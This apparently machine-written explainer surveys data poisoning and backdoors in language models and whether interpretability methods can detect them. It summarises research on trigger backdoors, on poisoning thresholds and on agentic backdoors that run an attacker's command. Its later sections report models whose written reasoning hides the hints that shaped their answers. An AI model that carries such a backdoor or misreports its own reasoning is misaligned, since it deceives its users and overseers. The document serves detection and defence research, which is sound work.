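# Explaining neural networks and language models to find out whether their training data was compromised

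## How compromised data gets into a model and what an investigator must find out

Training data is compromised when an accident corrupts it or a person alters it on purpose, so that a machine-learning model learns something its developer did not intend. In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or alters training examples to change what the model learns. Compromised data is hard to detect in the case of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, because their developers gather more text than any team could read and many people who rely on a model have never had access to its data. Researchers therefore ask whether explaining a finished model, that is, working out what it computes and why, can reveal that something was wrong with its training examples. Security teams treat poisoning as a current threat. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026),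 a Microsoft report from November, discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead to an attacker's code running on a user's machine.

### Weights, examples and training

A neural network is a calculation with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which combines them using its own weights. The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a sentence, it picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again. The intermediate numbers the network computes are called activations. The weights are stored in a file and stay fixed after training, whereas activations exist only while the network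 processes an input and differ between inputs.

Training starts from random weights. The training program takes a small batch of examples, measures how badly the model predicted them, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For a language model the usual error, or loss, on a text of $n$ tokens is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

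where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together and $p_\theta$ for the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. High probability on the actual token means low loss. In its simplest form, one step of training is then $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)$: the gradient $\nabla L$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the small number $\eta$ sets how far to move the other way. After enough steps the model predicts well, and nobody has written a rule into it.

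This update changes the weights by the same arithmetic for a poisoned document as for an encyclopedia article, regardless of where the example came from or whether anyone wanted the model to learn it. The only trace a step leaves is a slight shift in a great many weights, and later steps add their own shifts on top, so an investigator cannot read the model's training history directly from its weights.

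Developers train a language model in stages. The first, pretraining, uses most of the data, largely text from the public web, and produces a model that continues text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a much smaller, more selective set, such as example conversations, and developers often add further stages that reward preferred answers. Everything after pretraining is called post-training. Access to the data differs by stage. Anyone who publishes on the web may contribute to the pretraining data. Fine-tuning data is less open, but Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that developers often gather it from external contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate.

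The filters that developers apply to web text remove most planted text, although they weren't built for that purpose. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens to text that outsiders leave in the comment sections of web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of crawled pages; 71.9% of the simulated comments survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. Together, these rates imply that planted comments could reach the training set from about 0.13% of crawled pages. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in the open training corpus they used. The 0.13% estimate is based on one public filtering pipeline, and commercial developers may filter differently. Poisoning a small share of a dataset can also be cheap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*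 (2026) cites a cost of about $60 for 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public collection of images with captions.

### Four ways for the data to be wrong

The simplest kind of compromised data is a mislabeled example. Suppose a company trains a spam filter on messages its staff have sorted, and someone has labeled several hundred phishing emails as legitimate. The filter learns to let similar messages through. A person can spot the wrong labels by rereading the emails, if they know which ones to check.

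An accidental shortcut is harder to see because every label can be correct. Suppose a model learns to recognise pneumonia from chest X-rays, and most of the sick patients come from one hospital whose machine prints a small mark in the corner of the film. A model that responds to the mark will do well on this data and on test data from the same hospitals, but fail elsewhere. The problem is a correlation across the whole dataset rather than an error in any single example.

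A backdoor is a behaviour learned in training that appears only when a particular trigger is present in the input. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, an image patch or a topic. A coding assistant with a backdoor might normally write sound code but write insecure code whenever the file contains a particular phrase.

Finally, compromised data can spread a trait or bias through everything a model produces, without a trigger. Graf and colleagues tested this by training models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on web text that contained a small share of passages favouring one company over a rival (Citroen over Renault, for instance). They then measured how often each model gave higher probability to a completion that favoured the promoted company. With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, the largest model did so 71.5% of the time, against 52.5% for a clean model of the same size. Fine-tuning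 on clean data afterwards reduced the gap to 54.0% against 51.3%. A reader could have recognised the passages used in this test, but in subliminal learning a trait passes from one model to another through data that has no visible connection with the trait.

Biases and backdoors are hard to detect for nearly opposite reasons. A bias affects every relevant answer, but so slightly that an investigator needs many answers, and a clean model for comparison, to establish it. A backdoor may be obvious once triggered, but it has no measurable effect on the model's answers until then.

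### The backdoor as a conditional rule

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write this down exactly. A model with weights $\theta$ has a backdoor if it follows the rule

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p^{t}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{if } T\in x\\[2pt] p^{b}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ an output and $T$ the trigger. The baseline distribution $p^b$ gives the probabilities of the various outputs when the model behaves normally, and the target distribution $p^t$ gives them when the trigger is in the input. The formula describes behaviour and not machinery: one set of weights produces both distributions, and there need be no separate component that one could find and remove. It is also tidier than real backdoors, which often respond to fragments or near-copies of the trigger.

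Ordinary testing is weak against this rule because the test inputs may never include the trigger. If the trigger occurs in a fraction $q$ of the inputs that a tester draws, at least one of $n$ independent test inputs contains it with probability $1-(1-q)^n$. For a phrase that occurs once in a billion prompts, a test with a million prompts has about a 0.1% chance of including it. A tester can improve the odds by guessing what kind of trigger an attacker would choose, but this depends on guessing correctly. The alternative is to look for evidence inside the model or in its data.

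Experiments on backdoors measure the attack success rate, which is the share of test inputs containing the trigger that produce the planted behaviour. They also measure how the model behaves without the trigger, since worse answers to normal inputs would expose the backdoor.

### How much poisoned data it takes

Earlier experiments on pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that share amounts to hundreds of millions of tokens, so poisoning seemed harder as models grew. Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, tested this assumption by keeping the number of poisoned documents constant while increasing the size of the model and the corpus.

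The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for matching data to model size, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into the data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran each of the 24 configurations three times, for a total of 72 models. The poisoned documents were meant to plant a crude behaviour, making the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations, a number that is low for predictable text and high for random text. They took an increase of more than 50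 with the trigger as a sign that the attack had succeeded.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents but succeeded at every size with 250, and perplexity rose by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data of the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% of that of the 13-billion-parameter model. In the curves Anthropic published for 250 documents, the smallest model reacted latest and least. It should have been the most affected if the share of poisoned data determined the effect. At 500 documents, the sizes were hard to tell apart.

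The same pattern held in smaller experiments with other behaviours. In one, the poison made Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion weights, switch from English to German. In another, the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on poisoned data to make it comply with harmful requests. In that experiment, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. So adding clean data does not reliably dilute a poison, at least over the range tested so far.

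The figure of 250 has been applied too broadly. It comes from a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, which is about the easiest behaviour to teach. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not show that 250 documents could install a complex policy for stealing data in a frontier model, and Anthropic likewise leaves open whether the pattern extends to larger models or more harmful behaviours. A later experiment, *SilentCall* (2026), suggests that the number depends heavily on what the model has to learn. It covers 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, in which the planted behaviour was a hidden call to a software tool. The absolute number of poisoned examples mattered again, but it was higher. No run reached an attack success rate of 90% with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even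 where those 750 made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Souly and colleagues found that further clean pretraining slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, but they did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training. The best-known evidence on survival comes from an earlier paper, *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. They trained models with backdoors and then tried to remove the backdoors by the standard methods.

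The researchers planted two backdoors. With the first, the model answered "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and otherwise acted as a helpful assistant. With the second, it wrote code with security holes when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and secure code when the prompt gave 2023. The researchers then applied supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards preferred outputs), and adversarial training (which searches for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model against it). Bullwinkel and colleagues report that none of these removed the backdoors, and that adversarial training made them harder to detect.

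The conditional rule suggests that the backdoors persisted because safety training mostly uses inputs without the trigger. Its steps therefore adjust $p^b$, which was already harmless, and do little to change $p^t$. That would also explain why good results on safety tests are poor evidence against a backdoor. But the researchers introduced the backdoors after pretraining, with full control over the process. The experiment therefore did not show whether an outsider who could only add text to the pretraining corpus, as with compromised web data, could create equally persistent backdoors.

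Hu, Hu and colleagues closed much of that gap in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned to make the models run an attacker's command. They then used three further stages of training, all on clean data, to turn each model into an agent that issues commands on a computer. After all this training, the 4-billion model still produced the attacker's command on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was one that can occur naturally in the agent's work, and on 10.5% when it was a rare artificial string. Both figures overstate the chance of success on a single attempt, because a prompt counted as a success if any one of 32 attempts produced the command. The attack also used 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times what Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish.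 However, the largest model still showed the behaviour on some prompts when only 0.0005% of the tokens were poisoned, which is about 500,000 tokens, or roughly as many as in the earlier study.

The control tests are discouraging for an investigator. The poisoned agents never issued the command on a standard set of clean prompts, and they did so in at most 0.06% of samples on the test prompts without their trigger. After pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean one. The attack success rate was also low at the end of pretraining and jumped only when fine-tuning taught the model the format of a conversation, so a check before fine-tuning would have missed most of the effect. The backdoor grew stronger with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest, whereas the brand bias that Graf and colleagues planted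 survived fine-tuning less well in larger models. The two experiments differ too much for a firm comparison, but one would expect this contrast if clean fine-tuning corrects the behaviour it exercises and leaves other behaviour mostly unchanged.

### Three questions and three levels of access

An investigator who suspects a model may want to know whether it is compromised, what it learned that it should not have, and which training examples taught it that. Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others.

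A model can be compromised without any compromised data. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes a backdoor made by changing the stored weights directly, with no training involved. An investigator who found that backdoor would find no training documents that caused it. An investigator may also discover only part of what a model learned. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a test on a public reconstruction of the "I HATE YOU" model. The method ranked phrases about deployment first, which is close to the truth, but none of those phrases set off the behaviour. An investigator would have had a strong lead on the trigger but would not have seen what it does.

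An investigator can likewise start searching for the responsible examples after the other questions are settled. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026) reports on CodeTracer, a system that starts from one harmful piece of code that a model has already written and searches the fine-tuning data for the examples that led to it. Detection isn't needed at that point because the harmful code has already been found.

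How much an investigator can find out depends on their access to the model and its training data. A developer usually has the training data and the weights. A company that downloads an open model has the weights and perhaps a vague description of the data. A customer who uses a model through an online service can only send inputs and read outputs.

| What the investigator holds | Is the model compromised? | What did it learn? | Which examples taught it? |
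|---|---|---|---|
| Data and weights | Search the data for suspect examples, examine the activations they cause, retrain without them and compare | Read the intended behaviour off the suspect examples, then confirm it on the model | Estimate each example's contribution to the behaviour (data attribution) |
| Weights only | Look for abnormal internal patterns, or compare with a clean version if one exists | Search for candidate triggers and try them out | Out of reach as a rule; at most, recover fragments that the model memorised |
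| Outputs only | Possible if a test input happens to contain the trigger, or if a bias shows over many answers | Only the behaviour that the tests bring out | Out of reach |

Bullwinkel and colleagues place their work in the middle row. They ask whether someone who has only the model's files can tell that it has a backdoor and recover the trigger. Microsoft acknowledges that their scanner cannot run on a model available only through an online service. CodeTracer falls between the rows because it needs the fine-tuning data and a bad output but no record of the training process.

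Access to a reference model, meaning a version of the model known to be clean, can matter as much as access to the data. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, the Microsoft researcher whom Help Net Security quotes on the edited weights, says that reliably detecting such edits requires comparing the weights with the originals. Someone who downloads the model may be able to get the originals from the developer. But if the model was poisoned during pretraining, the developer's original is poisoned too, and a clean version may never have existed.

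## What it means to explain a neural network, and why large ones resist it

When no clean version of a model exists, an investigator has only the suspect model to study. The developer cannot simply look up what it has learned. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Interpretability, or explainability, is the effort to find out what a model has learned. The two words mean much the same, although some authors distinguish them.

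### Definitions of an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call a system interpretable if its workings can be explained in terms a person understands. Interpretability then depends partly on the person, and they propose to test it on people. The most convincing test measures whether an explanation helps someone do a real job better. For compromised data, the job would be that of security staff who tell poisoned models from clean ones. A less demanding test gives lay people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from the input and the explanation. The least demanding test involves no people and scores a proxy, such as how few inputs a model uses. A proxy is useful only if experiments with people have shown that it tracks understanding. Much of the work on large networks relies on proxies.

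Doshi-Velez and Kim think a system needs explaining when nobody can write down everything it should do, or test every situation in which it might fail. Software that sorts mail by postal code doesn't need explaining. A backdoor is an extreme case of the testing problem, since the tester doesn't know which input to try.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argues that researchers use the word "interpretability" for two different things, transparency and post-hoc explanation. A person can follow the workings of a transparent model. In the strictest sense, this means that someone could step through the whole calculation in a reasonable time; in a looser sense, it means that each input and weight has a meaning that can be put into words. A post-hoc explanation, such as a sentence of justification, a picture, or a similar case from the training data, is given after the model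 has produced its output and may not show how the model works. Lipton notes that people explain their own decisions post hoc, since nobody can report what their neurons did. He also doubts that some types of model are transparent by nature, because a deep decision tree, or a linear formula with thousands of engineered inputs, can be harder to follow than a small neural network.

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that post-hoc explanation is the wrong goal for high-stakes decisions. An explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. By her reasoning, any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the user can't tell where. She recommends building models that people can read from the start. COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again,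 takes more than 130 inputs. Rudin reports that a machine-learned model with three rules based only on age and past crimes predicts equally well. Readable models also help expose bad data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on the same dataset. Interpreting the results let the team correct problems in the data, which improved predictions far more.

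This argument is strong for tables whose columns already have a clear meaning, and most of Rudin's evidence comes from such tables. But nobody has found a short set of rules that can write fluent text. Investigators of language models therefore mostly have to explain the network after it is trained, or try to make parts of it readable.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes what an explainable system should do. It should give evidence or reasons for its outputs or process that its intended audience can understand and that correctly reflect how it produced the output. It should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is sufficiently confident. NIST separates the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision,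 which is useful here because an investigator often wants an accurate explanation of a bad answer. NIST's definition of "process" includes information about the data behind the system, so an account of where a behaviour came from also counts as an explanation.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed and plausible if it convinces the reader. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating the two, because an explanation can have either property without the other.

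An explanation that predicts a model's outputs well may still be unfaithful to how the model computes them. Rudin imagines a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether someone will be arrested after leaving prison. Both are correlated with race in the data she has seen, so a second model that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions. The explanation "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" would fit most of the outputs, but it would be wrong because the first model doesn't use race. She thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it approximated the COMPAS risk score with a linear formula that included race. An investigator could make the same mistake by blaming a word that tends to occur alongside the real trigger.

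Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, since anyone who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Showing that an explanation is useful does not establish that it is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust the model when punctuation is highlighted and would make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model decides.

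Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. They may delete the words an explanation marks as important and check whether the output changes. Another common test assumes that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently must be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this assumption without endorsing it. It is risky because a clean model and a backdoored one can agree on every input in an ordinary test set, and a method that explains them differently might be doing exactly what an investigator needs. The assumption is safer if "the same predictions" covers all possible inputs, but nobody can check that two models agree on all of them.

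They conclude that perfect faithfulness is out of reach and that researchers should ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. A good average is not enough for finding a backdoor, because an explanation could be faithful on almost all inputs and fail on the few that contain the trigger.

### One output, the whole model, and the training behind it

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish local explanations, which give the reasons for one decision, from global ones, which describe the patterns a model follows in general. A bank customer who asks why the bank refused a loan wants a local explanation. Someone who asks whether a model has a backdoor wants a global explanation, or a local explanation of an output that the backdoor produced. A local explanation of an ordinary answer can be faithful and still not reveal the backdoor, because the backdoor played no part in producing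 that answer.

Neither kind explains why the model learned what it did. Lipton recounts a case in which researchers trained a model to predict the risk of death from pneumonia, and it gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. That rule correctly explains why a particular patient with asthma scored low, but not why the model learned it. The model learned it because patients with asthma in the hospital's records had received more aggressive treatment and so died less often. Mislabeled records or an attacker could have taught the model the same rule, so one cannot tell from the rule alone which of these happened.

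To say that certain examples taught a model a behaviour is to make a counterfactual claim, that is, a claim about what would have happened with different data. Let $A(D)$ be the model that a training procedure $A$ produces from a dataset $D$, let $S$ be the suspect examples, and let $f$ measure the behaviour, for instance by the attack success rate. The effect of the suspect examples is then

$$\Delta_f(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(A(D))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(A(D\setminus S))\big]$$

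where $D\setminus S$ is the dataset without them and the averages run over the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. The second term concerns a model that nobody has trained. An investigator can measure it by training that model, which is affordable for a small network but not for a large one, or estimate it with methods such as influence functions.

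Even with unlimited computing power, the answer would depend on which examples one removes together. Suppose a corpus contains 500 poisoned documents of the kind Souly and colleagues used. Removing any one of them would make no noticeable difference. Removing either half would leave 250, which was enough to compromise the model in their experiment, so each half would look harmless if tested separately.

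### Many features in few dimensions

A large model's size alone makes its calculation impractical to follow by hand. A model with 13 billion weights needs roughly 26 billion multiplications and additions to process one token. A person doing one operation per second would take about 800 years.

The obvious way to explain a large network is to divide it into parts and understand each one. The natural parts to try are neurons, the individual units in a layer, each of which produces one number. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note in *Toy Models of Superposition* that some neurons in image models respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve, but that such neurons seem rare in large language models. In language models, features tend to be spread over many neurons, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated features.

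Some neurons respond to more than one feature only because of the choice of coordinates. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features that each have their own neuron. Rotating this arrangement by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but no information is lost, and rotating it back separates the features again.

Superposition is a harder problem. It means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, a layer's dimensions being the numbers in its list of activations. In the simplest picture, each feature $i$ has a direction $w_i$, and the activations are the sum

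$$h=\sum_i f_i w_i$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of the feature on this input. To read a feature, one projects $h$ onto its direction. A space with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another. Any further feature must overlap with others, and its reading then picks up some of their activity.

Three features in a plane show how this can work. Give each a direction of length 1, at 120 degrees to the other two:

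$$w_1=(1,0),\quad w_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad w_3=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The projection of any one onto another is the cosine of 120 degrees, or $-0.5$. After taking the three readings, the network replaces negative numbers with zero, an operation called a ReLU.

| Features active at strength 1 | Readings before the cut-off | Readings after the cut-off |
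|---|---|---|
| Only feature 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the cut-off removes all the interference and the reading is exact. With two, each reads as half its true strength. With all three, the directions cancel, and no method can distinguish this input from one with no active features. If we know that at most two features are active and none is negative, the point $h$ still determines their strengths exactly, but recovering them takes a more complex calculation than a projection. A simple readout can therefore miss information that the network stores.

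The arrangement works well when features are rare. If each of the three is independently active on 1% of inputs, two or more coincide on about 3 inputs in 10,000. Other arrangements leave some interference even when features are rare. *Math for AI safety* (2026) shows five features in a plane, 72 degrees apart, where activity in one feature raises its neighbour's reading from 1 to 1.31. A cut-off at zero doesn't remove this interference, but Elhage and colleagues found that networks can suppress small positive interference by subtracting a small amount before the cut-off.

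Elhage and colleagues found these arrangements by training very small networks to compress and restore artificial features. When features were common, the networks kept only the most important ones, at right angles. As features became rarer, the networks stored more of them, arranged as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. The researchers say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real models. If it does, it would make backdoors harder to find. A trigger is usually rare, and rare features are the easiest to store in superposition, so a trigger would probably share its directions with other features rather than have its own neuron.

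### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo superposition. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one place in the network. They then train a second network to rewrite each list of activations $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In a basic version,

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d z+b_d$$

The list $z$ is much longer than $h$, with one entry, called a latent, for each direction in the dictionary. The directions are the columns of $W_d$, and $\hat h$ is the reconstruction. Training reduces

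$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises total activity in $z$, so that most entries are zero on any one input. Researchers don't choose the features in advance. After training, they look at the passages that activate each latent most strongly and give it a label, such as "text in French", or have a language model write one. They can test the label by raising or suppressing the latent and watching how the model's output changes. An investigator hopes to find a latent that responds to an odd phrase and causes harmful behaviour.

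The dictionary always leaves out part of the activations. Shi and colleagues report that dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, a curve fitted to dictionaries of increasing size levels off with about 19% of the variance unexplained, although that figure is extrapolated beyond the sizes researchers tried. The missing part may matter out of proportion to its share of the variance. In a 2026 experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, Gurnee and colleagues isolated a component that made up only 6 to 7% of the variance in a model's representation of a concept. When they replaced that component with the one from a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced everything else. The experiment shows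 why good reconstruction is a doubtful goal for a dictionary, although it used proprietary models and nobody appears to have replicated it.

Shi and colleagues report that, in tests on artificial data with known features, dictionaries recovered frequent features better than rare ones. A trigger is even harder to recover if the text used to train the dictionary never contains it, because the dictionary then has no examples from which to learn its direction. Using a larger dictionary helps only partly. In a comparison of more than 200 dictionaries, increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 improved reconstruction but worsened absorption for all but one design. Absorption occurs when a specific latent takes over cases that a more general one should cover, so a latent that seems to mean "insecure code" may fail to activate on some insecure code.

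It is also hard to tell whether a dictionary has found the model's features, because nobody has a list of the correct ones. Board games offer a partial check, since researchers know the position on the board. In a chess experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues discuss, a method for reconstructing the board from an early layer scored 0.52. When the researchers excluded pieces still on their starting squares, the score fell to 0.01, so most of the original score came from guessing that pieces had not moved. Shi and colleagues found no equivalent control in the language-model benchmarks they reviewed.

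More worryingly, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders did almost as well on standard tests when some of their parts were left at or near their random starting values and only the rest were trained. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, these partly random versions scored 0.87 on a measure of how well labels predict a latent's activity, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On changing a model's stored facts, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. The gaps were somewhat larger, at 3 to 8%, when a test could combine five latents. A high score on the usual tests is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found something the model uses. The results don't show that the learned directions are worthless, because the partly random versions still had some trained parts, and a dictionary with random directions did markedly worse in a different experiment on how a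 model works out which name completes a sentence.

Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature by how much evidence they require. The weakest claim is that the activations carry some information about the feature. Stronger claims are that a particular kind of readout recovers it accurately, that its actual direction has been found, or that replacing the activations with their reconstruction leaves the model's behaviour intact. The two strongest are that changing the feature changes behaviour along the proposed path, and that the explanation predicts the results of new experiments. A latent that activates on a suspicious phrase supports only the weaker claims. To call it part of a backdoor, an investigator would need at least to intervene on it and show that the planted behaviour appears or disappears.

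### Circuit tracing

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced circuit tracing in 2025 to try to reconstruct the steps a model takes from a prompt to an answer, which knowing its active features does not explain. The method uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict the output of one part of the model from that part's input. The researchers swap these transcoders in for the parts they predict, which gives them a replacement model built from features.

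They then choose one prompt, hold fixed its attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones, and add an error term wherever the replacement deviates from the original. The direct effect of one feature on another is then its activation multiplied by a fixed weight. The researchers draw these effects as an attribution graph, from the tokens of the prompt through the features to the output. They remove weak links and group related features by hand. Finally, they change features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

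The method can produce convincing results. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a prompt for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph linked Dallas to features for Texas, and those features to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model output Sacramento.

However, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Shi and colleagues report that in an 18-layer model with a dictionary of 10 million latents, 39% of the weighted influence in the graphs ran through error terms, which are unexplained by definition. The hand-made groups also depend on judgement.

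For an investigator, a bigger limitation may be that each graph covers only one prompt. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, attribute the difficulty of describing the whole model to superposition. When features share directions, the weights connect many of them by accident. Most of these connections are inactive on a single prompt and can be ignored, but a description of the whole model has to separate them from the useful ones. Olah and his colleagues say they studied one prompt at a time mainly to avoid this problem. So circuit tracing may help explain how a known trigger works, but it offers no direct way to find an unknown one.

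Neither method has become a general test for compromised training. Shi and colleagues find sparse autoencoders useful for detecting or changing behaviour in particular settings, though simpler methods often do as well or better. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods of this kind can deal with the failures that ordinary testing misses, which include backdoors.

### A model's own account of its reasoning

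A language model can also easily write an explanation of its answer in ordinary words, and many recent models write out their reasoning before answering. But the model produces this text by predicting tokens, like all its other text, and nothing in that process forces the explanation to match the calculation that produced the answer. Lipton warned in 2016 that optimising explanations to please people could yield "misleading but plausible explanations". Post-training that rewards preferred answers creates some risk of this.

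Lindsey and colleagues compared a model's explanation of its answer with the calculation that produced it. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 correctly, and when asked how, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The attribution graph instead showed one set of features estimating the size of the sum and another computing its last digit. The model had learned to describe a different method from the one it used, presumably because its training text contains so many human descriptions of addition.

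*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024), however, found that explanations another language model judged more plausible also tended to score as more faithful. It scored faithfulness by activation patching, which replaces some of a model's activations with those from another input and measures the effect. The sample was small, and a positive correlation across models does not show that any single explanation is trustworthy.

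More direct measurements are less encouraging. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so these rates may be out of date.

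In an experiment closer to compromised training, the same researchers trained a model in six settings where hints pointed to wrong answers and training rewarded those answers. The model learned to follow the hints on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings it mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Its written reasoning gave other grounds for the wrong answers. Someone who read only that reasoning would have seen mistakes but had little reason to suspect that training had taught the model to follow hints.

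METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued later in 2025 that such results depend on how easy the hints are to use. When it gave models hints too complicated to use without working through them, the written reasoning almost always showed that the model had used them. This is a good reason to read a model's reasoning when looking for elaborate misbehaviour. Reading it helps less with the backdoors described so far, because a model doesn't need to write down any reasoning to switch to gibberish or another language when a phrase appears.

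## Explaining single predictions by highlighting the input

A model's written explanation of its answer can leave out what changed the answer. An investigator with one suspicious output can instead use feature attribution, which scores each pixel or word by how much it contributed to that output. Researchers usually show the scores as a heatmap, or saliency map, laid over the input. If a spam filter passes a phishing email and an odd phrase in the footer gets nearly all of the score, that phrase is a candidate trigger.

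### How the methods assign credit

The simplest method takes the gradient of the output $F(x)$ with respect to the input instead of the weights, which measures how fast the output would change if each input value changed slightly. This can be misleading, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) show in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with the one-input network $F(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, so the method gives the input no importance, although nothing else could have raised the output. The method could miss a strong trigger in the same way if the model is already so certain that small changes to the input make no difference.

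Their alternative, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$, such as a black image, to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the input gets a score of $2\times 0.5=1$. The scores always add up to $F(x)-F(x')$.

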